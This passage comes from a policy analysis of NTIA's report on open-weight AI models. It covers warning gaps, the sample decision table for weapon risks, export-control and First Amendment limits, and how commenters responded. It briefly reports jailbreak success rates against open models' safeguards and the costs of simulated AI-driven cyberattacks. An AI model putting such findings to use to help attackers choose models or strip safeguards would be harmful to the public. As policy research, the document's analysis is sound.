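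| Measurement | Gap | Longer than NTIA's inquiry? | Longer than the eight-month rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | 2 months at release, 3 by December | No | No |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Only on the stricter test | No |
| AISI, cyber | 4 to 7 months | Only in the simulated attacks | No |
| Barry, cyber | 6 to 7 months | Yes | No |
| *How far behind are open models*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | Yes | Barely |

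Even this comparison is generous to the government, because it counts from the day the closed model comes out and allows no time for testing. A new law would usually take even longer. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

The Commerce Department might be able to act more quickly, in weeks, through export controls, because Congress has exempted them from the usual comment procedure and NTIA named export-control law as one possible basis for restrictions. An agency could also write a rule in advance that would take effect only once tests showed a particular ability. But an agency that waits for a warning before starting an ordinary rule will almost certainly finish after the open-weight model is released.

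The warning is more useful for measures that don't need a rule. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders at first, and according to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Those vulnerabilities still had to be fixed, and defenders outside the programme got no such help. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that a gap of a few months can reduce harm. However, Anthropic made the decision to limit access itself, and that decision did not depend on government monitoring.

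### Models that outsiders cannot see

Raschka counts only publicly available models, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI also warns that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. The published figures therefore probably understate the gap between the models closed companies have internally and those anyone can download.

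This helps officials who have access to unreleased models. If a company has a model for three months before it releases anything equally strong, testers who saw it at the start have three more months to prepare. Everyone else sees only the shorter gap between public releases. If the company never releases the model, an open-weight model could be the first one with a dangerous ability that the public can examine. Officials who had known about the danger might also find it hard to justify a restriction, because the evidence would be a company's secret.

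Developers of open-weight models have unreleased models too, and these can shorten the warning, because a rival may have finished training an open equivalent by the time a closed model comes out. Moonshot did give a little notice. Willison (2026) recorded in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company offered the model through its API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. That left 12 days for anyone to test the model while Moonshot could still decide not to release the weights, which is enough time for some tests but very little policymaking.

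### Equal scores and unequal danger

An open model can match a closed one on benchmarks and still be less dangerous. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks on software and reduced it before publishing the weights. The model's score on a general index would therefore overstate the risk of cyberattacks, at least until someone trains the ability back in. Nobody outside Moonshot could check its account before the weights came out.

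An open-weight model can also be more dangerous than a closed one with the same score. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never past those of the Claude models they tested with safeguards on. Open models may also be much cheaper for attackers. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for $85, but it did not get as far as the other two in these attacks, so extra attempts might not make up the difference. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, however, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task against $12.50 for Opus 4.5, a difference that would matter to a criminal with many targets.

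Officials could handle these differences by testing directly for the dangerous ability, with safeguards removed and at a realistic cost, instead of relying on general scores. This takes more work than reading a public index, and it has to cover both open-weight and closed models.

### Open models that come first

The method gives no warning when no closed model has the ability first. NTIA wrote that closed models were "currently" good indicators of what open ones would later do, which was fair for general-purpose language models but less true of biological design tools. Evo, the open tool that someone retrained on data about viruses, works with DNA, RNA and proteins, and by NTIA's account fits most of the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Officials would have learned little about when such a tool would appear from watching closed chatbots improve. Retraining is a further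 problem, because abilities that outsiders add after release may never have existed in any developer's model.

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym suggests that the same could happen with language models, at least in narrow areas. To get any warning of such an ability, officials would have to test the open-weight model itself before its weights came out. The US government can ask Zhipu or Moonshot for this access but has little power to require it.

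## Thresholds, the sample decision table and the measures it could trigger

A few months' warning is useful only if officials already know what would alarm them and how they would respond. NTIA wanted the government to work out both separately for each risk, and it filled in a sample decision table as an illustration. It set no real thresholds, and it left open whether the law allowed the strongest responses.

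### How the trigger would work

NTIA proposed that the government maintain a portfolio of risk cases. Each case describes one way in which future open-weight models might cause harm, and the portfolio would include unlikely cases as well as probable ones. For each case, officials would keep:

- one or more leading indicators of the risk;
- a threshold for each indicator;
- a set of policy responses that could reduce the risk.

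An indicator can be technical, such as how well AI agents act on the world outside the computer, or how often a model makes things up. It can also be social, such as how many people have adopted a system, or how easily people can buy a material that becomes dangerous when combined with AI. When the indicators meet their thresholds, the government "should consider intervening" with one or more of the responses.

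NTIA did not explain how several indicators combine. It wrote of "indicator(s)" meeting "threshold(s)", which could mean any of them or all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials track how often a model completes a cyberattack by itself, with a threshold of 50%, and how many people use it, with a threshold of one million. A new model that succeeds 80% of the time in laboratory tests before release meets only the first threshold. Officials could consider acting before release if one threshold is enough, but would have to wait until a million people use the model if both are required.

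NTIA wanted officials setting the thresholds to consider not only risk but also the full benefits of open models and the legal and international difficulty of enforcing a restriction. A high threshold could mean that the risk is tolerable or that a restriction would be hard to enforce, and outsiders could not tell which. Officials could also count the benefits twice, first when they raise the threshold because of them and again when they ask whether the risks "substantially outweigh" the benefits before acting.

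### Ten factors in place of one number

Officials also have to decide which models to examine. Biden's order selected them mainly by size. NTIA accepted that a simple threshold, such as the amount of computation used in training, could serve as a first filter, but it expected any such threshold to go out of date as algorithms, model designs and chips improved. It thought people might one day be able to train models comparable to the best of 2024 on personal computers. Size was already a poor guide to some risks, since some biological design tools had only hundreds of millions of parameters and a person could make a deepfake video on a home computer.

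NTIA instead listed ten factors to consider. The table groups them by when an official could know the answer to each, although NTIA arranged them differently.

| When officials could know | Factors |
|---|---|
| Before or during training | Number of parameters; computing power used in training; training data (its size, quality and confidentiality, and how hard it would be to reproduce); architecture and training methods; types of information the model handles, such as text, images or genetic data |
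| Once testers have the finished model | Range of tasks it can do; abilities it was not explicitly trained for; measured performance on particular tasks, including how it interacts with people |
| Once someone has worked out how the model could be misused | Specific uses that would cause specific harms |
| After release | Number of people, organisations and systems that use it or feel its effects |

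The factors officials can know earliest are weak evidence of danger. The number of users greatly affects the harm, but for an open-weight model nobody knows that number until restricting the model has become pointless, so officials would have to forecast it from similar models.

NTIA said that the list was incomplete and that the importance of each factor would vary with the situation, so two agencies could apply the list to the same model and disagree. Such disagreement is tolerable when deciding what to monitor, because wrongly including a harmless model wastes only some testing. It would be a much bigger problem when deciding what a developer may publish.

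### The sample table

In the appendix to its report, NTIA worked through one risk case, in which a language model guides someone through the steps of making a weapon. Foundation models might increase the number of people able to make a weapon and reduce the team size and coordination they need, making it more likely that a malicious person inside the United States builds and uses one. NTIA treated this as separate from the risk that sophisticated scientists use AI to invent more potent weapons.

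The case has two indicators. One is how much training a person still needs to make the weapon with a model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to no special training. The other is how hard the materials are to get, from a specialty supplier with licensed sellers and buyers down to a local shop or an internet search. Evaluators would start by red-teaming the most advanced open and closed models. Subject experts would judge how much the models helped and whether they suggested substitutes for hard-to-buy materials.

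In the table, "models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting access to specific materials. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who train closed models through an API on certain data, such as biological or chemical data.

| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
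|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
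| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

NTIA stated that the template shows "how the decision-making process might work" and does not suggest specific thresholds or measures. However, the template's cells are the only place where NTIA showed what its trigger might look like in use.

NTIA's example is a person with a specialised master's degree who can use a language model to make a weapon with materials from a specialty supplier that faces no legal restrictions. The government should then consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it only requires suppliers to track purchases of the materials, the case moves down one row of the table, where the entry is the same. If it licenses both sellers and buyers, the case moves to the bottom row, where the entry is "do nothing", so the government has dealt with the risk, as measured in the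 table, without restricting any model.

That solution works only until models improve. If a later model lets a hobbyist make the same weapon, still with heavily regulated materials, the entry becomes "models" alone, presumably because tightening the rules on materials would achieve little more. Eleven of the 16 cells include restrictions on models, but in nine of those the agency could choose another measure instead. In the other two, which cover heavily regulated materials and people with modest training, restricting models is the only option.

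Some entries in the table are hard to explain. Restricting models is an option if someone with a master's degree can make a weapon from things in a local shop, but not if someone with a doctorate can. NTIA may have thought that too few people have the right doctorate for a restriction to be worthwhile, or that those people would manage without AI. Controls on fine-tuning closed models appear in eight cells, but they wouldn't stop someone from fine-tuning an open model at home.

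The table also doesn't distinguish closed models from models that are already public, so the same cell covers both. If testers find the ability in a closed model, the government can still try to keep it out of later open releases. If they find it in a model that anyone can download, restricting models achieves much less, and controlling materials may be the only measure that still helps.

### An absolute measure in a marginal framework

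NTIA's sample table covers who can make a weapon with AI and what they need to buy. It omits what open weights add over closed models, search engines or open models already released, which is the comparison NTIA used to define marginal risk. The closest NTIA came to that comparison was having experts consider "the additional assistance that the model provides", but their judgement does not appear in the table.

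Applying the table literally can raise false alarms. Long before language models existed, people used published instructions to make crude explosives from ordinary shop goods. If a hobbyist can do the same with a chatbot, the case falls in the top row, where restricting models is one of the responses for the agency to consider, even if the chatbot adds nothing. NTIA would presumably have wanted the experts to notice this. It said that evaluators might need separate profiles for different risks, but it gave them no step for subtracting what people could already do.

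The table can also miss a real increase in risk. Suppose a model raises the success rate of people with master's degrees from 5% to 40%. If the experts had already judged that such people "can" make the weapon, the case stays in the same cell. NTIA did not specify how often a person has to succeed, how many attempts they get, or how many people the weapon could kill.

Agencies could fix the first problem by filling in the table several times. In a hypothetical case involving lightly regulated materials, testers might find that people need a doctorate to succeed with web search, but only a master's degree with either a jailbroken closed model or a new open one. AI would have moved the case from "do nothing" to "models or materials", but open weights would have added no risk beyond that of closed models. The government would have good reason to worry about AI but no reason to single out open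 weights. If the open model also let a hobbyist succeed and the closed one did not, that one-column difference would be the marginal risk.

There is a good argument for keeping the absolute measure too, because it catches small increases in risk that add up across releases. It also suits the remedy NTIA listed, which restricts access to closed models as well as open weights. But NTIA does not explain how an official should choose when the absolute measure would trigger action and the marginal one would not.

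### What nobody has to do

Crossing a threshold would not oblige anyone to act. NTIA wrote that the government "should consider" intervening and that the responsible agency "may or may not" decide to recommend the options in a cell. It referred to "the government agency responsible for managing the risk scenario" without naming one. It set no deadline for writing the first risk case, no limit on how long an agency could deliberate after a threshold was met, and no requirement to explain a decision to do nothing.

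NTIA had a reasonable defence for leaving out the numbers. It advises on telecommunications policy, and it wanted people who understand each danger in detail to maintain the risk cases. Several agencies were already monitoring AI risks in their own fields with their own methods, and NTIA thought the government should defer to them in those fields. Biden's size threshold also showed that a fixed number can quickly become outdated, since within six months a model below it was outperforming one above it.

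That defence applies better to numbers than to everything else, such as a responsible agency's name or a deadline, which a better training method would not make obsolete. Even numbers can come with a review date. A threshold based on what a model helps a person do should also last longer than one based on model size, because making a pathogen is as dangerous with a small model's help as with a large one's. NTIA could have left every figure to the experts and still recommended that a named agency publish its first thresholds within, say, six months.

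The omission matters because an agency that starts choosing its thresholds after a worrying test result will use up much of its few months' warning deciding whether the result is serious.

### From licensing to email filters

NTIA described a range of possible restrictions on models. The most severe would stop a developer from distributing a model at all, even through an API. A milder one would let the public use the model on the developer's servers but forbid publication of the weights. The government could also require developers to get a licence before releasing certain classes of model.

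Under structured access, the government would set guidelines on which abilities a developer may offer, in what form, and to whom. Vetted researchers might get the weights while everyone else gets an API. A single leak can defeat this. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone had posted the weights online by early March, as NTIA noted in an endnote. A staged release can also leak, and it is slow. NTIA quoted an estimate that substantial research on a model's social effects takes "multiple weeks, months, and sometimes years", and someone else could easily publish an equivalent model before then.

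NTIA also suggested that the government could require hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites or offer them only in select cases. Determined people would still share the files directly. But in a comment NTIA quoted, the software platform GitHub pointed out that most things posted online remain obscure and that platforms largely determine what people find. Such a requirement could therefore reduce casual misuse, such as teenagers making fake sexual images, much more than it would reduce the risk from a terrorist who knows what to look for.

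NTIA expected that in many cases the most effective measures would not involve the weights. Besides controls on materials, it mentioned better filters for targeted scam emails, designs that flag possible misinformation to users, limits on access to datasets about weapons, and stronger protection for personal data. Some enforcement agencies had already said that their existing powers, such as those against discrimination, covered AI. Measures like these still work after a model is public, whichever country it came from, but they are weakest against harms that require little that can be filtered or restricted.

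The sample table omits the option of letting developers publish a model after making it safer, which falls between restricting the model and doing nothing. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that the government should require all developers to reduce risks to acceptable levels. Because users can strip ordinary safeguards from open weights, developers would have to make changes that survive fine-tuning, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

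### Whether export law reaches published weights

NTIA wrote that the government might be able to impose restrictions under existing laws "such as the Export Administration Act", or through Congress, but said it had not considered legal authority in detail. The example was out of date because Congress repealed most of that act in 2018, and the Commerce Department's export regulations now rest on the Export Control Reform Act.

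The regulations have an exclusion that closely fits open weights. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, they do not apply to unclassified software or technology that has been made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example by posting it on a public website. When the department's Bureau of Industry and Security created a control on model weights in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it therefore covered only certain advanced closed-weight models. According to the National Law Review, the control excluded open-weight models, apart from some that developers had made by training an open model much further. A company could need a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer, but it did not need one to publish them. The Trump administration rescinded the control in May 2025.

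The department has narrowed the exclusion before. It still controls some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool can turn directly into a gun. The eCFR describes such files as "ready for insertion" into the machine. Model weights are similar in that someone with the right equipment can use them without understanding them. An exception for the most dangerous weights would therefore have a precedent, but it would still have to survive a constitutional challenge.

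Officials could also act while the weights are still private. The Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it needs a licence for a particular export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one to require a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's closed models, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. The letter is the quickest tool available because it needs no public comment period.

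It may not be lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, published the same month, doubts that answering a foreigner's questions counts as exporting the model, because the user never receives the weights. The essay also notes that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, yet covered foreigners from every country. It considers a transfer of the weights much more likely to count as an export. The department therefore probably has stronger authority over weights than over chatbots, but only until the developer publishes the weights.

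It is less clear whether a letter could forbid publication itself, because the developer would need a licence for an act that takes the weights outside the regulations. Emergency sanctions powers do not easily solve this problem. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that Congress has barred the President from using them to control "informational materials", which might include a model.

Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. For an American model, one obvious chokepoint is before the weights go online. American officials can't intervene at that point when a Chinese developer trains and publishes its model at home.

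### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. In a comment to NTIA, a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that courts might apply it to export controls on publishing weights. The comment relied on cases about computer code. In the best known, from the 1990s, the State Department refused to let the mathematician Daniel Bernstein publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein because cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas.

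Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that these cases do not protect weights. The court in Bernstein's case expressly declined to rule on object code, the version of a program that machines run. It later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court could rule again. Weights resemble object code because even a skilled engineer can't read billions of numbers and see an idea in them. Rozenshtein, a law professor who generally supports open models, borrowed another scholar's analogy that a padlock is the best possible explanation of how it works, but that doesn't make it speech. He allowed exceptions, such as distributing weights to protest AI regulation.

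Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, took the opposite view four days before NTIA's report came out. He argued that a language model's weights are data that represent a body of human speech, and that choosing this body is an editorial judgement, like compiling an anthology. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. He also argued that it doesn't matter that people can't read the weights, since they can't read the etchings on a disc either.

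Paradis is right that unreadable data can be speech. The comparison with a disc is less convincing, because a model produces new text, including instructions its developer never chose to give, rather than playing back a particular recording. No settled rule decides between the two views. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) still considered it unclear in October 2026 whether weights are speech.

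If Paradis is right, a law aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly designed to serve a compelling government interest. Preventing biological attacks is surely compelling, but a rule covering every model above 10 billion parameters would not be narrow, since most such models are harmless. A rule for models that have failed a specific test would have a better chance, so NTIA's move away from size thresholds makes legal as well as technical sense. Paradis limits his argument to language models and assumes that models of things like protein folding get only the protection given to scientific data, so restrictions on biological design tools might be easier to defend than restrictions on chatbots.

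The type of restriction matters too. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour restricting the release of dangerous models and think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. But they warn that if a court disagrees, an outright ban could come close to a classic prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, and to justify one on national security grounds, the government has to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Because a release cannot be reversed, it is easier to show that the damage would be irreparable than that it would be direct and immediate, since the harm depends on what some unknown person later does with the model.

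A licensing scheme has better prospects in court. According to Mark and Scher, courts can accept one that restricts speech if it sets clear standards for granting or refusing a licence, requires prompt decisions, allows judicial review, and makes the government justify each refusal. The scheme doesn't need these safeguards if a court finds that it regulates only how people distribute something and not its content. Vagle argues that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech.

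The process NTIA outlined would meet at most one of the four requirements. NTIA put the burden on the government by asking for significant evidence of risk before any restriction. But the sample table doesn't set a clear standard, because an agency "may or may not" act on what a cell lists, and NTIA provided for neither deadlines nor appeals. NTIA kept the scheme flexible so that experts could adapt it. However, the more discretion officials have over what people may publish, the less likely a court is to uphold their decisions. A licensing system would need much firmer rules than the sample table, and Mark and Scher expect that Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could run one.

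## How supporters and critics of open release judged the reasoning

Many of the organisations that judged NTIA's reasoning had already told the agency what they wanted. Supporters of open release had asked it to focus on marginal risk, and several of them praised the finished report. Some of the more cautious commenters agreed that the models of early 2024 did not yet call for restrictions, but disagreed with the supporters about later models and about whether developers should have to show a model is safe before publishing its weights.

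### The test supporters asked for

NTIA wrote that commenters "generally agreed" that an analysis of marginal risks and benefits was appropriate. In an endnote, it quoted 17 of them, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Bommasani and colleagues, whose research had introduced the concept.

Some of these commenters treated the size of the marginal risk as an open question. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group wanted federal agencies to assess it, fund research on it, and consider it when buying AI. According to Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024), scholars there and at other institutions urged policymakers to amplify the benefits of open models while studying the marginal risks further. Others thought the question was already answered. GitHub wrote that the available evidence did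 not support restrictions. The software company Databricks thought the benefits substantially outweighed the marginal risks, and wanted developers to be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level".

The commenters also named different baselines. Meta wanted to compare open models with closed models and older technologies, and the Center for Democracy and Technology added smaller models that carry similar risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security mentioned only pre-existing technologies. In the passages NTIA quoted, no commenter specifically named open models already released, which became the baseline in NTIA's third condition. Phrases like Microsoft's "existing systems" could include them, however.

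These differences can change the result. In the earlier invented example, the same open model added 5 percentage points of risk compared with web search but only 1 compared with a jailbroken closed model. Two people who chose different baselines could therefore disagree about the model's marginal risk while both sincerely telling NTIA that they supported a marginal-risk framework.

Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, explained why the marginal risk test appealed to supporters. They thought the benefits of open models outweighed the risks, and worried that vague talk about safety would frighten legislators into overstating the dangers. So they asked policymakers to name measurable and foreseeable harms as precisely as they could. This is a fair demand of anyone proposing a restriction, but nobody can measure the harm from a biological attack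 that has not happened. For rare catastrophes, policymakers can meet the demand only if tests of what a model could help someone do count as measurements.

Trivedi and Meysenburg asked for common transparency and accountability requirements for all foundation models, open or closed. They did not want openness to exempt developers from rules.

Other commenters opposed restrictions for reasons that depend less on the size of the marginal risk. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) compared open models with encryption, which governments had also tried to control. It argued that restrictions would slow innovation and weaken competition without reducing the risk. If that is right, the size of the marginal risk hardly matters. The Reason Foundation argued in *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) that the market should decide how open models are, although it wanted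 policymakers to work with industry on systems for evaluating AI.

### What more cautious commenters asked for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk that people will lose control of AI systems smarter than they are, proposed the strictest test. In *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), it told NTIA that developers should publish weights only if they can be confident that doing so will not cause significant harm.

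To test for deliberate misuse, MIRI wanted evaluators, including some from outside the company, to try to get dangerous help from the model, using every feasible way of making it more capable, such as fine-tuning. If the model could meaningfully help someone cause significant harm, MIRI wanted its weights kept private. This is an absolute test, so a developer could not pass it by pointing to an equally dangerous model that someone else had already released.

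MIRI thought current AI systems probably weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It also acknowledged that outside researchers need access to models to study their dangers, and considered this an important reason to make current models more open.

MIRI wrote that nobody can reliably rule out dangerous capabilities even in a finished model, partly because people may later discover better ways of using it. Applied strictly, that reasoning would prevent any model from passing, even those MIRI wasn't very worried about. MIRI evidently accepted an informal judgement that weak models are safe. It is hard to know when a model has become too strong for such a judgement, and MIRI didn't propose a threshold.

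OpenAI (2024) also wanted testing before release, but only for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create. The developers of these models would check for catastrophic risks and reduce any high risk before releasing the model in any form. OpenAI wanted to exempt cheaper models because testing could use up much of a small developer's budget and the evidence suggested these models were much less dangerous.

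OpenAI applies the same test to open and closed models, but the results can differ. OpenAI said it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were misusing its models, which would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. For an open model, OpenAI wanted testers to try harmful modifications before release. A model could therefore be safe enough to offer through an API but too dangerous to publish. The test accounts for much of the difference between open and closed release without requiring anyone to calculate marginal risk.

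OpenAI had a commercial interest, because it sold access to closed models and its proposed test would be harder for open ones to pass, but it did not ask for a ban. It wrote that the best American AI industry would include both kinds of release, and that there wasn't yet enough evidence to say that catastrophic risks were imminent or to rule them out. It also suggested preparing society for dangerous models, for instance by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access so they could strengthen their defences. The weakest part of its proposal is the spending threshold. Training gets cheaper, so if a dangerous model costs hundreds of millions of dollars one year, an equally dangerous one may fall below the threshold a few years later.

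The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) is closer to NTIA's own reasoning. The center accepted that marginal risk mattered and that small studies had not shown that language models made people significantly better at planning biological attacks. But it called current capabilities "a poor proxy" for those of the near future, and said the reassuring results might be "cold comfort", for several reasons:

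- In OpenAI's test, experts with GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures of accuracy, though not by a statistically significant amount.
- No study had measured how much a model deliberately trained on virology would help, or a language model combined with a biological design tool.
- Laboratory skill was becoming less of an obstacle, because people could pay to use automated laboratories remotely and AI models had shown that they could direct laboratory robots.

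The first reason for caution is suggestive but weak. If GPT-4 made no difference and the five measures were independent, the chance of improvement on all five would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. But the same people took all five parts of the test, so a group that was slightly stronger by chance could easily have scored higher on everything. The other two reasons are better because they concern dangers that the existing experiments were not designed to detect.

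The center wanted the government to consider mandatory limits wherever the risks of open access to a model exceed the benefits. It was most concerned about models that make it substantially easier to recreate extinct or laboratory-only viruses, or create new pathogens, that could cause a pandemic. It said it was not suggesting export controls on models "today", but wanted officials to prepare narrow ones for use when necessary. It also asked NTIA to consider whether people could get equally dangerous models from sources outside American control, which is a marginal comparison.

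The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended improving the forecasting of highly capable AI and preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. NTIA's monitoring plan partly addressed the first recommendation, but NTIA only reserved the second as an option.

NTIA also cited two other groups that are often wary of AI companies. It quoted the Future of Life Institute on the idea that openness is a spectrum, and cited the Electronic Privacy Information Center when it discussed models disclosing confidential information. Neither citation shows what test the group wanted for deciding whether to restrict weights.

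### Whether the commenters "generally agreed"

NTIA's claim of general agreement is accurate for the 17 commenters it quoted, who were about 5% of the 332 who wrote in. Its endnote cites no dissenters. NTIA introduced the quotations as examples, not as a full list of supporters, but they cannot show how common disagreement was.

In an endnote, NTIA quoted the Johns Hopkins center on the importance of marginal risk above existing technologies. The center did support comparing models with existing technologies, so the quotation isn't false. But NTIA left out the center's warning, shortly afterwards, that the comparison could be misleading when based on current models.

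MIRI fits the claim less well. It compared AI with search engines and thought AI might be more useful to criminals because it can combine information and explain it to a particular user. But it told NTIA there was no rigorous way to evaluate the harms and benefits of publishing weights, and its own test did not require one. Someone who holds that view might accept marginal risk as a useful research question but reject it as the basis for deciding what developers may publish.

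NTIA had also steered commenters towards the comparison. It asked about the comparison in its request for comment. On 22 March, five days before the deadline, NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, said in a speech that Trivedi and Meysenburg quoted that the agency had already learned the importance of focusing on "marginal or differential risks and benefits". Organisations that wanted to influence NTIA had good reason to use the same language.

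The sentence is therefore fair if it means only that many commenters thought the comparison worth making, because they did not agree on the baseline or on how much marginal risk would justify a restriction.

### The verdicts after publication

The advocacy group Public Knowledge welcomed the report on the day it came out. Its senior policy counsel, Nick Garcia, said NTIA had correctly concluded that many of the supposed justifications for restrictions lacked concrete evidence. He accepted the premise that people who want a restriction must produce the evidence for it. His summary left out NTIA's finding that the evidence also could not rule out future restrictions, but he welcomed the plan to expand the government's ability to monitor models and respond flexibly.

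Kevin Bankston, a senior adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, also argued in a statement published by the government technology news site MeriTalk that there was not yet enough evidence of "novel risks" to justify new restrictions, while the evidence of benefits was much clearer. But a risk does not have to be novel to be marginal, as NTIA's finding on fake sexual images shows. Bankston's point about benefits is stronger for research and privacy than for competition, where NTIA had doubts.

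In the Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), Trivedi said NTIA was right to focus on marginal risks. He described the evidence as uncertain, which is closer to what NTIA found than describing it as favourable to open models, and called the plan to collect more evidence the right starting point.

Mozilla agreed with NTIA's method but wanted the government to do more. Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* (2024) repeats the finding that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future, and praises the focus on marginal risk. Mozilla also asks the government to invest in open-source AI, help its developers establish norms for responsible release, and involve civil-rights, competition and science agencies in policy. These steps would have moved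 NTIA towards the third option it had considered, active government promotion of openness.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy judged the report as an exercise in risk management. It thought that monitoring first and responding to specific risks later was consistent with sound cybersecurity policy. It was also the only one of these organisations to point out that marginal risks must "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits before the government considers intervening, which it called "a relatively high standard" but did not object to. It described the monitoring system as robust, which was too favourable because NTIA had only outlined the system and the government did not yet have the capacity to run it.

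The writer Brian Chau had the most mixed reaction, in *Doomsday Isn’t Coming, But Politicization Might Be*, an essay published in From the New World on the day of the report. Chau was pleased that NTIA had listed concrete benefits next to risks he considered purely hypothetical. He was especially encouraged by its discussion of geopolitics, because he thought the US would stay dominant by offering the world the best models, not by trying to keep a permanent research lead over China. But he rejected NTIA's premise that nobody could yet tell whether AI's benefits or harms were greater. He thought the benefits were so clearly greater that even weighing the two seemed too cautious.

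Chau also praised the section on weapons for recognising that making a weapon is often harder than learning how to make one. He liked the sample decision table, with some reservations, and asked whether, in its third row, restricting information was really better than changing the supply chain. This objection fits the fourth row better, because it is the only row that offers no alternative to restricting models.

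He also concluded from the table that safeguards can be useful even if experts can defeat them, because they still stop ordinary users. That is reasonable for closed models, but with an open model, one expert can remove the safeguards and share the result for ordinary users to download.

Chau mainly attacked NTIA's treatment of bias. He feared that government pressure to remove bias would lead developers to build political preferences into their models, and gave the example of Google's Gemini, which he said had refused to depict white people. He also disputed NTIA's claim that open weights make it much easier to test for discrimination, saying it had cited no support. He argued that people can test for discrimination by looking at a system's outputs, and noted that the discrimination lawsuit NTIA cited concerned a closed tool for screening job applicants. He was right that outputs are enough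 to show whether a system treats groups differently, but weights help researchers investigate the cause and let them run as many tests as they like without the company's permission.

This dispute bears on restricting weights because NTIA listed measurements of racial bias among the possible indicators of risk. An agency could therefore set a threshold for bias and consider intervening when a model crossed it. Chau did not make this connection, though it would have strengthened his case. Under NTIA's scheme, officials decide which harms count, so people who trust the government to judge biological risks may still not trust it to judge political ones.

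His other complaints were about definitions. He saw no scientific basis for the threshold of tens of billions of parameters, and he objected that NTIA treated all foundation models as dual-use even though it admitted this was wrong. He disliked the term "dual-use" itself because it also describes cars, planes and microchips.

None of these supporters attacked the monitoring plan, and Public Knowledge, Mozilla, the Open Technology Institute and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy all welcomed it or the evidence it would produce. None asked NTIA to give up the option of restricting weights later. Chau came closest when he argued that restricting "dual-use" models would lead to American deaths, but even he called the sample table systematic and well defined, although most of its cells list restrictions on models. Supporters may have accepted the plan partly because NTIA asked very little of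 developers at the time. They might have reacted differently to a compulsory audit or a numerical threshold.

### Davidson's defence

Davidson defended the report in an interview with Axios. He acknowledged that some people thought the risks were very high, but said the government could not yet measure the marginal risk of open systems precisely. NTIA had therefore chosen to "monitor, but not mandate". He hoped that companies would share more information and that researchers would study the risks further. He added that requirements might eventually be necessary.

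Davidson's premise about measurement was correct, but his conclusion does not follow directly from it. If officials cannot measure a risk because they lack information, they could reasonably require companies to provide it. To justify relying on voluntary cooperation, he also needed to show either that companies would share enough without being forced or that the burden of a requirement would exceed the value of the information. He expressed hope about the first and did not argue for the second. His slogan was also milder than the NTIA report, which recommended compulsory audits of some closed models where the law allows them.

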